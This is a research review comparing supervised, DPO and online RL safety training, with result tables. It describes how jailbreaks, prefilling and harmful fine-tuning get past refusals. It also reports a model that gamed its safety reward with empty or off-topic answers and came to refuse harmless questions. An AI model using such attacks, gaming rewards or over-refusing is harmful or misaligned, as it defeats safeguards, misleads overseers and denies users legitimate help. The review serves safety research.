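# Comparing supervised, DPO and online RL safety training on a shared base model

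## The training methods and the tests

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse requests that could cause serious harm while still answering others. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a very large body of text. A pretrained model does not reliably refuse harmful requests, and developers train it to do so in three main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers token by token. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from fixed pairs of a better and a worse answer. In online reinforcement learning (online RL), it writes its own answers, and the algorithm updates it based on the reward each answer receives.

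Many developers use more than one training method. The open Tülu 3 recipe, for example, runs SFT, then DPO, then RL with rewards that a program can check. This makes it hard to tell from a finished model which stage made it safe, or whether another method would have worked better. To find out, researchers train copies of one model by different methods and then try to make each copy behave unsafely.

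### One request, three kinds of training

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that can illustrate all three methods, in which a user asks for detailed instructions for breaking into someone's house.

For SFT, somebody has to write the answer the model should give. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI. They hired about 40 contractors, whose demonstrations went into an SFT set of about 13,000 training prompts. (Their labelers put helpfulness first in the training data, even for potentially harmful requests, so the work is a source for the machinery more than for refusals.) In a safety dataset the demonstration for the burglary request is a refusal, and training minimizes

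$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ the written answer, $|y|$ its length, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, which gives a probability for each possible next token, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset $D$. If the model gives the opening "I" of the refusal a probability of 0.01, that token adds 4.6 to the loss. If it already gives "fulfill" a probability of 0.9 after "I cannot", that token adds only 0.1, so most of what the model has to learn is at the start of the refusal.

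The burglary guide does not appear in this loss, and training without rejected answers like it can still make them more likely. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, only on the preferred answers in a public preference dataset and tracked how likely the model was to produce the preferred and rejected answers. Both kinds became more likely, and some rejected answers ended up more likely than the preferred ones.

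DPO brings the bad answer in. Each training example now holds the request, a chosen answer and a rejected one. *QA-LIGN* (2025) shows how such pairs come about in practice: for each harmful prompt, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the chosen answer and an uncensored variant of the same model supplied the rejected one. The loss, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

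The chosen answer is $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "lose"). The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood when DPO began. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The logarithm $\rho_\theta(y)$ measures how much likelier an answer $y$ has become since training started, and the loss falls as the gap between its values for the two answers grows. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss falls as that gap grows. When training starts, both values are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the refusal about seven times likelier than before and the burglary guide about twenty times less likely, the gap is 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops only to 0.47, and training continues to widen the gap. With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss is already down to 0.08, so widening the gap further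 would reduce it little. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to its reference. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can also fall while the refusal itself becomes less likely.

Online RL needs no written answer to the burglary request at all. It needs the request and something that can score whatever the model comes up with. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model for this purpose: labelers ranked between four and nine model outputs per prompt, and the reward model learned to predict their preferences. The 31,000 prompts in their RL stage carried no human labels. The model then trains to maximize

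$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that a reward model with weights $\phi$ gives to answer $y$. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and is zero when the two are the same. $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses the initial SFT model as the reference and sets $\beta$ to 0.05. Without the penalty, the model can drift into odd text that happens to score well. The small $y\sim\pi_\theta$ is important because it means the answers come from the model in its current state. If the model refuses the burglary request in some samples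 and helps in others, the refusals score higher and become more common.

DPO and RL are closer relatives than the two formulas suggest. For a fixed reward $r$, the best possible model under the RL objective has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z(x)$, and that term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same request. The usual model of human choice puts the probability of preferring $y_w$ at $\sigma$ of that difference. Insert one into the other and the DPO loss appears. So under certain conditions the two methods have the same optimum. But a dataset of pairs covers only a tiny part of what a model might write, and how the methods behave on the rest is a matter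 for experiment.

Most online RL uses one of two algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO updates the model on its own samples and clips the updates to remove the incentive for a large change in any single step. It also trains a second network, the value model, to estimate the expected score. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, 64 in the original work, then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO because it relies on this comparison. In safety training, if all 64 answers to the burglary request comply, or all refuse, they score about the same and the reward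 provides little training signal.

Two offline methods, ORPO and KTO, often appear alongside DPO. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds a term to the SFT loss that raises the odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and it uses no reference model. KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is based on a theory of how people weigh gains and losses. It trains on individual answers labeled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs.

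| Method | Training data | Who writes the answers | What becomes likelier | What the loss pushes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Requests, one answer each | People or other models, beforehand | The given answer | No answer in particular |
| DPO | Requests, a chosen and a rejected answer | People, other models or an earlier copy of the model, beforehand | The chosen answer, relative to the rejected one | The rejected answer, relative to the chosen one |
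| ORPO | As for DPO | As for DPO | The chosen answer | The odds of the rejected answer |
| KTO | Requests, answers marked good or bad | As for DPO | Answers marked good | Answers marked bad |
| PPO, GRPO | Requests and a reward | The model itself, during training | Its own answers that beat expectations | Its own answers that fall short |

### What the tests measure

In the simplest test, researchers send the model unmodified harmful requests. Qi and colleagues use HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and report the share that the model answers harmfully. Good scores on direct requests are now easy to get and prove little, so researchers also test models under attack. The share of harmful answers is then called the attack success rate (ASR), and a lower rate is safer.

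A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses five jailbreaks written in ordinary language, including role-play and translation into Zulu. For other jailbreaks, an optimizer searches for a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the model more likely to begin with a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is". In prefilling, the attacker writes the compliant opening directly into the model's answer and lets the model continue. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this.

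The remaining tests change the model itself. In harmful fine-tuning, an attacker trains it further on examples of compliance. Qi and colleagues used 100 examples to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's safety-trained chat model. Its ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps and 87.9% after six. In benign fine-tuning, a company adapts the model to its own task without intending harm, but the model may still lose some of its safety. When the same researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize chat conversations, its ASR rose to 23.4%. Training on grade-school mathematics raised it only to 3.3%, and the ASR of Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT hardly changed on either task. Safety retention, the share of the safety gain that survives later training, evidently depends a good deal on the model and the data.

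All these numbers come from labelling thousands of answers, usually with an automated judge. The judge is another language model, which is given the request, the answer and a set of criteria, and labels the answer as harmful or not. Searching for phrases such as "I cannot" would take less computation, but an answer can open with a refusal and then help. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared its judge, Llama-3.1-70B, with expert annotators on 1,920 question-answer pairs. The judge and the annotators agreed on 98.4% of the safety labels and 63.2% of the conciseness labels. The safety result is reassuring for plain harmful questions, but it may not carry over to jailbreaks, where answers can be garbled, half-compliant or in another language.

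None of these tests can distinguish a careful model from a useless one, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Researchers therefore also need to measure over-refusal, which is how often the model turns down harmless requests, including those that merely look dangerous ("how do I kill a Python process?"). Janiak and colleagues report both a false acceptance rate, for harmful requests answered, and a false rejection rate, for harmless ones refused. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) plots safety against over-refusal for its SFT, DPO and RL models, which is probably the fairest way to show them. The trade-off also appears within a single method. *QA-LIGN* found that a smaller batch size may make its DPO model safer but clearly makes it less helpful on innocent prompts, a loss that ASR alone would not have shown.

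### Why the method might matter

Prefilling and fine-tuning attacks work surprisingly well against models that refuse nearly every direct request. Qi and colleagues attribute this to shallow safety alignment, their term for safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer.

They first found that refusals are highly uniform. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They then made the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, begin its answers with similar phrases. Without a required opening, it answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. That fell to 16.4% when its answer had to begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining had already taught the model how to continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach it to begin one.

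Next they checked whether released models take this shortcut. They collected harmful answers to the same requests and measured the KL divergence between each safety-trained model and its pretrained counterpart at each token. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. In an extreme case, training could push the first factor to zero and leave the second at one. The model would then look perfectly safe in ordinary testing, but anyone who supplied the first token would get the rest. Real models are less extreme, but prefilling five tokens gave an ASR of 42.1% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and prefilling forty gave 57.0%.

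Qi and colleagues give separate reasons why SFT and RL would stop at the opening tokens. SFT data lacks responses that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, because people don't write them. In RL, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward has almost no opportunity to penalize what follows one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an argument based on the gradients of SFT and DPO. Suppose the pretrained model, once some way into an answer, gives every next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. Then the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ bounds how strongly the weights affect the network's raw scores. Training therefore changes the model very little at positions where its predictions are already nearly certain.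 The premise holds only loosely, since the probabilities measured on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B rose steeply after the opening tokens but only to around 0.5. The bound also applies to the start of training, not to its whole course. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces the problem to gradients that concentrate on early positions.

The choice of method may matter more than these explanations imply. They suggest that every method stops at the same easy solution, but the gradient argument covers only SFT and DPO, not online RL. The measurements come from released chat models whose makers combined several methods, so they cannot show what any single method does. Safety training also need not be shallow. Qi and colleagues used plain SFT to train Llama-2-7B-Chat further on a mix of ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals.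 In half the cases, the refusal began only after a stretch of harmful answer. The ASR with five prefilled tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, although the model remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also reports a training design in which the changes spread over a stretch of assessment before the model commits to an answer. Since data can change the depth of safety training even when the loss stays the same, a comparison of methods that lets the data vary may reflect differences in the data rather than the methods.

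### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The first thing to match across the arms of the experiment is the starting checkpoint, and the choice of checkpoint affects what the experiment can measure. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time in one test, which leaves much room for improvement, while Llama-2-7B-Chat gave none. An experiment that starts from a model that already refuses can measure how much safety each method removes, or how each method fares under attack, but it can show little about which method teaches refusal best. Vennemeyer and colleagues, for instance, hold data, architecture and optimization fixed across six training objectives, but they measure the loss of safety, starting from instruction-tuned models and training them on subjects like mathematics and law. Janiak and colleagues start from the pretrained LLaMA-7B, give it one round of SFT, and then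 train separate versions with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO.

Instruction-tuned models are not always safe, either. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model that followed instructions, including harmful ones. Its developers tried DPO three times, once with pairs the model had generated itself. They concluded that when the habit of complying is strong and the dataset is small, DPO can fit its training pairs perfectly without changing the model's behavior. This doesn't show that DPO fails in general, but it does show why reports of DPO results should describe the starting model, and why low training loss can't replace testing the model's freely generated answers.

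The arms should also see the same prompts and get the same amount of training, but the amount of training is hard to define. In one pass over a prompt, DPO uses two answers and GRPO may use 64, so matching the arms on steps, prompts, tokens or computer hours gives four different experiments. *QA-LIGN* handles this sensibly by training one DPO model for as many steps as its RL method and another for eight times as many.

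The source of the training answers can matter as much as the loss. *Beyond SFT* (2025) trained two reasoning models on the same safety dataset, STAR-1. The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 became notably safer, while IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview hardly changed, apparently because the dataset's answers resembled what DeepSeek-derived models already write. *DeepSeekMath* isolated the effect of the answers' source in mathematics. It fine-tuned a model on correct solutions sampled either from the original model or from the current model as training progressed. The two methods performed about equally early in training, but sampling from the current model did clearly better later, when that model had diverged from the original.

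The training answers cannot be matched completely between SFT and online RL. An SFT dataset is fixed before training, while online RL generates its answers during training, and each update changes the next batch. RL can be given a fixed dataset to force a match, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did to compare it fairly with offline methods. Their PPO variant trained only on stored answers, with a reward of +1 or −1, and performed about as well as DPO on all but their largest model. But they say that calling it PPO is somewhat imprecise, because it doesn't sample from the current model, which is what makes PPO online.

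Training SFT on the model's own fresh answers also fails to match it to RL. Without any selection, the expected update is exactly zero, because the model is imitating what it already does. If a rule selects which answers to keep, that rule is a reward, and the procedure becomes a simple kind of online RL. An SFT arm and an RL arm therefore always differ to some extent in who wrote the training answers. Experimenters can estimate how much this difference contributes to the gap in results by adding an arm in between, such as SFT or DPO on answers sampled once from the starting checkpoint.

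## Experiments that include an online RL model

Online RL takes more compute than SFT or DPO because it has to generate and score new answers during training. Researchers have tested whether it also makes models safer by comparing it with training on fixed answers. Online RL often does better, but how much better depends on the starting model, the training answers and the attack, and in some experiments it does worse.

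### The first comparisons

The earliest large comparison, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), predates DPO. Crowdworkers attacked Anthropic models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Some models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model learns from people's preferences. Others had only a prompt that asked for harmless answers, or used rejection sampling, where the model writes several answers and a preference model picks the least harmful. The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and the others showed no such trend. The models with rejection sampling were still the hardest to attack at every size, though often because their answers were evasive. A good preference model can therefore make a model much harder to attack without further training, provided that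 the model already writes some harmless answers.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama 2 models on a public dataset of safety preferences. The PPO models gave safe answers almost every time, while the DPO models did much worse. DPO improved when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe answers, and it came close to PPO on safety when they repeated DPO with fresh answers from the model itself. Part of PPO's advantage therefore seems to come from the answers it trains on rather than its loss. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the methods on the same preference data and found PPO slightly better on average, with safety among the areas where it gained. Its safety tests covered toxic text and needless refusals but not jailbreaks.

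### PPO and offline methods on direct requests

Janiak and colleagues compared PPO with three offline methods, starting from a LLaMA-7B checkpoint trained on ordinary instructions but no safety data. The checkpoint answered 91.4% of the harmful requests in one test set, so every method had plenty of room to lower that rate. They trained all four versions on about 9,700 instruction examples and 10,800 safety examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, with each safety example pairing a safe answer with an unsafe one. For PPO, they also trained a reward model on these preferences.

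They then tested the models on held-out requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, which resemble the training data, and on requests from two datasets the models had not seen, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered when sampling with little randomness (a temperature of 0.1).

| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails (unfamiliar) | DataAdvisor (unfamiliar) |
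|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| Best of 16 answers | 13.3 | 54.0 | 88.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |

All four methods look reasonably good on familiar requests, where PPO ranks third. They differ more on unfamiliar requests. The ORPO model answered half of the DataAdvisor requests and the KTO model more than a third, while the PPO and DPO models answered almost none. Neither DPO nor PPO is clearly better, since DPO did better on two of the three sets and PPO on the other.

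For the "best of 16" row, the researchers sampled 16 answers from the starting checkpoint and kept the one that PPO's reward model scored highest. This barely helped on DataAdvisor, although rejection sampling had worked very well for Ganguli and colleagues, probably because the starting checkpoint produced few safe answers to choose from. At a temperature of 1.0, where the 16 answers vary more, the share of harmful answers fell to 73.9%. PPO reached 0.4% with the same reward model because each update makes refusals more common, and this change can spread to requests that the starting checkpoint would almost never have refused.

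ORPO may have done poorly because of the SFT term in its loss, as the researchers suggest. That would fit the idea that imitating given answers generalizes badly, but the experiment can't test it directly because no model received SFT on the safety data. The row for the starting checkpoint shows what happens without safety training, not the effect of SFT. A low rank in one experiment also doesn't settle how well ORPO works in general. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared it with two kinds of SFT on three newer models and found no all-round winner.

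A second experiment suggests that the ranking of the offline methods is fragile too. In an appendix, Janiak and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2, without PPO, and sampled at a temperature of 1.0. The DPO model answered 42.4% of the BeaverTails requests and 42.1% of the DataAdvisor requests, while the KTO model answered 16.9% and 15.8%. The excellent DPO results on LLaMA-7B are therefore weak evidence of how DPO will do on another model. Because the experiment left out PPO, it doesn't show whether PPO would have done better.

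The models' safety came with few false refusals. At the low temperature, none of the four wrongly refused more than 2.7% of the requests in any harmless test set. But this was an easy test, because the requests were ordinary instructions that didn't look dangerous. The researchers had also tuned PPO's KL penalty with false refusals in mind, because these rose steeply once the model moved too far from its reference. The models differed more in how they refused. On DataAdvisor, the judge rated DPO's refusals at least as constructive as the reference answer about 56% of the time, against 22% for PPO. DPO's answers were also longer, including on harmless requests where the extra text wasn't useful.

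All of these were direct requests, so the results don't show how the models would fare against jailbreaks.

### SFT, DPO and RL under jailbreaks

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* includes all three kinds of training and tests the resulting models with jailbreaks. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, started from Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model that does not reason before it answers. They first gave it light SFT on about 3,600 examples in which DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, thinks about a harmful request and then replies. This taught the model to write out its reasoning, then a marker that ends the reasoning, then the answer. The examples didn't need to be safe, because the next stage trained the model for safety.

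In that stage the researchers trained four kinds of model on the same 2,000 prompts and tried to match the amount of computation:

- SFT: the model imitated eight reasoning traces and answers from DeepSeek-R1 for each prompt.
- DPO: the model learned from four pairs per prompt, which the researchers made by ranking eight responses with the reward used for RL.
- RL without reasoning: the model wrote eight answers per prompt, with no reasoning before them, and GRPO updated it on their scores.
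- RL with reasoning: as above, but the model reasoned before each answer. The paper calls this recipe TARS, for Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety.

The reward depends on the type of prompt. For a harmful prompt, a moderation system rates the answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as violence and hate. If $s_{\max}$ is the highest of these ratings, the safety reward is

$$r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_{\max} < 0.1 \\ 1 - s_{\max} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

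For a harmless prompt, the reward is the score from a general preference model that favors helpful answers, rescaled to between 0 and 1. For a harmful prompt, an answer that the moderation system rates at 0.6 earns 0.4, and a refusal earns 1. Reasoning models earn 0 if they break the format.

An empty answer to a harmful prompt also counts as safe, as does a remark that cocktails are sweet in reply to a question about Molotov cocktails. In early runs with only harmful prompts, the model learned this shortcut. Its answers got shorter, and it began to refuse harmless questions too. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, one such model cited the risk of injury to players in its reasoning and declined to explain. The researchers fixed this by adding harmless prompts, half of them ordinary instructions and half requests that only sound dangerous. They trained every method on five mixes, with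 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% harmful prompts. The five models for each method form a curve, so readers can compare the methods' safety at the same level of over-refusal.

To measure safety, the researchers attacked each model with 400 harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench and reported the defense success rate, which is 100% minus the ASR. They used four attacks:

- GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request, using the model's own gradients. Attacks that need such access to the model are called white-box.
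- AutoDAN, also white-box, evolves a readable jailbreak prompt over many rounds.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request again and again in light of the target's answers. It is a black-box attack, since it needs only those answers.
- PAP, also black-box, rewrites the request with techniques of persuasion. It was the only attack that the researchers did not optimize against each model.

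The measure of over-refusal was the number of questions the model answered in the safe half of XSTest, which contains harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

Averaged over the four attacks, RL with reasoning gave the best trade-off between safety and over-refusal. RL without reasoning came second, ahead of SFT with reasoning, even though the SFT model reasoned before answering and learned from a far larger teacher. Raising the share of harmful prompts in the training mix made the RL models safer but more prone to refuse, and hardly changed the SFT and DPO models. A developer using RL could therefore adjust the trade-off by changing the mix.

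The order of the two middle methods reversed only under GCG, where SFT with reasoning was safer than RL without it. This is probably because of how the attack works on a reasoning model. Optimizing the attack string against an answer that comes after a thousand tokens of reasoning would take too much computation, so the researchers aimed GCG at the start of the reasoning. When the attack works, the harmful text appears where the reasoning should be. The model may still write the end-of-reasoning marker and then a second, safe answer, and the researchers score only what follows the marker. A model without reasoning writes only one answer, so if GCG makes that answer harmful, the harmful answer is the one scored. The reversal is therefore better evidence about the value of a reasoning stage than about the difference between SFT and RL.

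A cleaner comparison is between the two models that reason. For the versions trained on an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the researchers counted how often the end-of-reasoning marker appeared and, when it appeared, how often the defense succeeded.

| Attack | Model | Responses with the marker | Defense success when the marker is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | RL with reasoning | 68.65% | 92.79% |
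| GCG | SFT with reasoning | 91.85% | 82.73% |
| PAIR | RL with reasoning | 99.89% | 94.45% |
| PAIR | SFT with reasoning | 94.79% | 72.97% |

GCG broke the RL model's output format in nearly a third of cases, far more often than the SFT model's. When the marker was missing, the RL model still resisted the attack 83.82% of the time, against 78.90% for SFT. In some of these cases it began with a compliant phrase and then switched to a refusal, and in others it kept reasoning without reaching harmful content. If these two percentages refer to GCG, as the surrounding discussion implies, the overall defense success rate under GCG is about 90% for RL and 82% for SFT. The gap was much wider under PAIR, at over 21 points among properly formatted responses.

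It is unclear how much of this is due to online RL, because the SFT model imitated another model's answers while the RL models learned from their own. The training signal and the source of the answers therefore changed together. To improve the SFT data, the researchers sampled 16 traces per prompt from DeepSeek-R1 and kept the 8 that scored highest under the RL reward. In another run, they used different harmful prompts and trained for longer. Neither version reached a high defense success rate. Since the filtered traces were selected using the RL reward, this is evidence against the idea that SFT failed only because its examples were bad, but a test in which SFT learns from the small model's own best answers is still needed.

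In the same runs, SFT's performance depended more on the learning rate than on the examples or the amount of training, which is a reason for caution. The main SFT and DPO models used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, 300 times that of the RL models. Janiak and colleagues trained their successful DPO model at $1\times10^{-6}$. The DPO model at Carnegie Mellon may simply have had bad settings, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it. The Carnegie Mellon researchers also used a variant of DPO that adds an SFT loss on the chosen answer, with a weight of 3, so their experiment tests a mixture of imitation and preference learning.

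The starting point also limits the conclusions. Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows little about which method would best teach refusal from scratch. RL without reasoning had its own warm-up, on answers alone, so it did not start from quite the same weights as the others. The RL results also depend partly on the SFT warm-up. When the researchers used a higher learning rate and twice as many passes over the data for the warm-up, the model wrote less varied answers and the RL that followed gave a worse trade-off.

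### Reasoning models and the source of the answers

Large labs had combined SFT and RL for safety before this. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o1 models to reason about the company's written safety policies. SFT supplies examples of such reasoning, and RL then rewards answers that follow the policies. An ablation (an experiment that removes parts of a method) compared the full method with versions that left the safety data out of one stage or both. Models with safety data in only one stage fell between the full method and the model with none, so each stage added something. The ablation does not show which method is better alone, because every model went through both stages and only the placement of the safety data varied.

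In *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried a similar approach on Llama3-8B and added DPO to the comparison. They first used SFT, with examples from GPT-4o, to teach the model to analyze a request in steps before answering. Then they continued with either DPO or PPO. For DPO, they sampled 16 responses to each prompt from the SFT model and paired good ones with bad ones, which gave 738 pairs. For PPO, they trained a reward model on pairs drawn from the same kind of samples and ran RL on the same dataset. Both methods started from the same checkpoint and learned from that model's own responses, but only PPO kept sampling as the model changed. They tested the models on 210 harmful requests disguised by elaborate scenarios and 210 harmless requests in the same style.

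| Model | Safe on harmful requests | No refusal on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 76.7% | 79.0% |
| SFT on plain answers | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| SFT with reasoning | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| SFT with reasoning, then DPO | 95.2% | 86.6% |
| SFT with reasoning, then PPO | 92.4% | 91.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that PPO gives the best balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. However, the test was small, and the DPO model refused only six more harmful requests and nine more harmless ones than the PPO model. Teaching the model to reason made a much bigger difference than the choice between DPO and PPO. This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of fresh sampling, and the result was a small shift along the trade-off.

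*Beyond SFT* compares SFT and RL on reasoning models. Its SFT models trained on STAR-1, a dataset of safe reasoning and answers. Its RL models used only the STAR-1 prompts, generated their own responses and learned from a general-purpose reward model's scores. The RL algorithm was REINFORCE++, a relative of PPO that needs no value model. The paper also trained models on another dataset, R2D-R1, using a preference method called contrastive pivot optimization (CPO). There is also an SFT model for R2D-R1, so the results contain two matched pairs, SFT and RL on STAR-1 and SFT and CPO on R2D-R1. Scores on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, and AIR-Bench, which covers risks named in regulations and company policies, run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

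| Training | Data | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B: AttaQ | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT | STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| RL | STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| SFT | R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| CPO | R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

RL beat SFT on the same prompts in all four columns, by 0.02 or 0.03 on AttaQ and 0.07 on AIR-Bench. CPO beat SFT on its own data in three columns and tied in the fourth. CPO and RL can't be compared directly because their datasets differ, and the choice of dataset had a larger effect than the choice of method. On the DeepSeek model, SFT scored 0.59 on AIR-Bench with STAR-1 but only 0.25 with a third dataset, SafeChain, slightly worse than the model's score without safety training.

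RL may have its clearest advantage when the SFT data are a poor fit for the model. SFT on STAR-1 hardly changed IBM's Granite model, but the RL version scored better than both the original and the SFT version in most categories of harm. This makes sense because in online RL the model trains on its own answers, so a mismatch with someone else's style cannot interfere with training.

The paper also reports that RL preserved reasoning ability better than SFT did. On the DeepSeek model, accuracy on AIME24, a mathematics competition, rose from 46.30% to 49.53% with RL and to 46.88% with SFT. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, RL gained 0.4 points and SFT lost 1.7. On Qwen3-8B, however, RL lost 1.2 points on GPQA-Diamond and SFT gained slightly.

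To see how training had changed the DeepSeek model's reasoning, the researchers measured its entropy at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a line of thought may branch. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token and is zero when the model is certain. On unsafe requests, average entropy fell from 0.24 to 0.12 with SFT and to 0.09 with RL. On mathematics problems, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 with SFT but only to 3.00 with RL. This smaller drop on mathematics may explain why the RL model kept its reasoning ability, although the evidence is a correlation in one model.

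The safety gains are harder to interpret. AIR-Bench counts refusals, and neither safety benchmark detects over-refusal. The evaluation included no targeted attacks. A reward model produces the AttaQ scores, which may favor the RL model because it was trained to score well on another reward model. RL's lead was smallest on AttaQ.

Over-refusal would be worth measuring because it can vary greatly with the training data. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, used SFT to teach refusals to a version of Llama 3 8B that other developers had trained to comply with harmful requests. They mixed in harmless examples to keep the model from refusing everything. When these were about 22,000 general instructions, the model refused 95.75% of grade-school mathematics problems. When they were 248 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones in the training data, it refused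 0.99%. Its ASR on HEx-PHI was 0% in one case and 2.1% in the other, down from 84.6%. An SFT model can therefore look very poor or quite good next to an RL model, depending on the harmless examples in its training data.

### When online RL gets too little signal

A later experiment with SFT, DPO and online RL gives a less favorable picture of RL. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. One of their baselines was ThinkSafe, a form of SFT in which each model learns from safe responses that it generated itself. The Carnegie Mellon experiment had no SFT model of this kind. The GRPO models also used the ThinkSafe training data. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests answered harmfully and, after the slash, the percentage of harmless XSTest questions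 refused.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-7B | R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 / 0.8 | 35.1 / 0.4 | 57.0 / 1.2 | 52.3 / 0.4 |
| GRPO | 32.6 / 0.8 | 27.7 / 2.0 | 31.9 / 6.4 | 18.8 / 25.6 |
| SFT on own answers | 9.6 / 2.8 | 9.1 / 1.2 | 40.2 / 0.4 | 27.1 / 1.6 |

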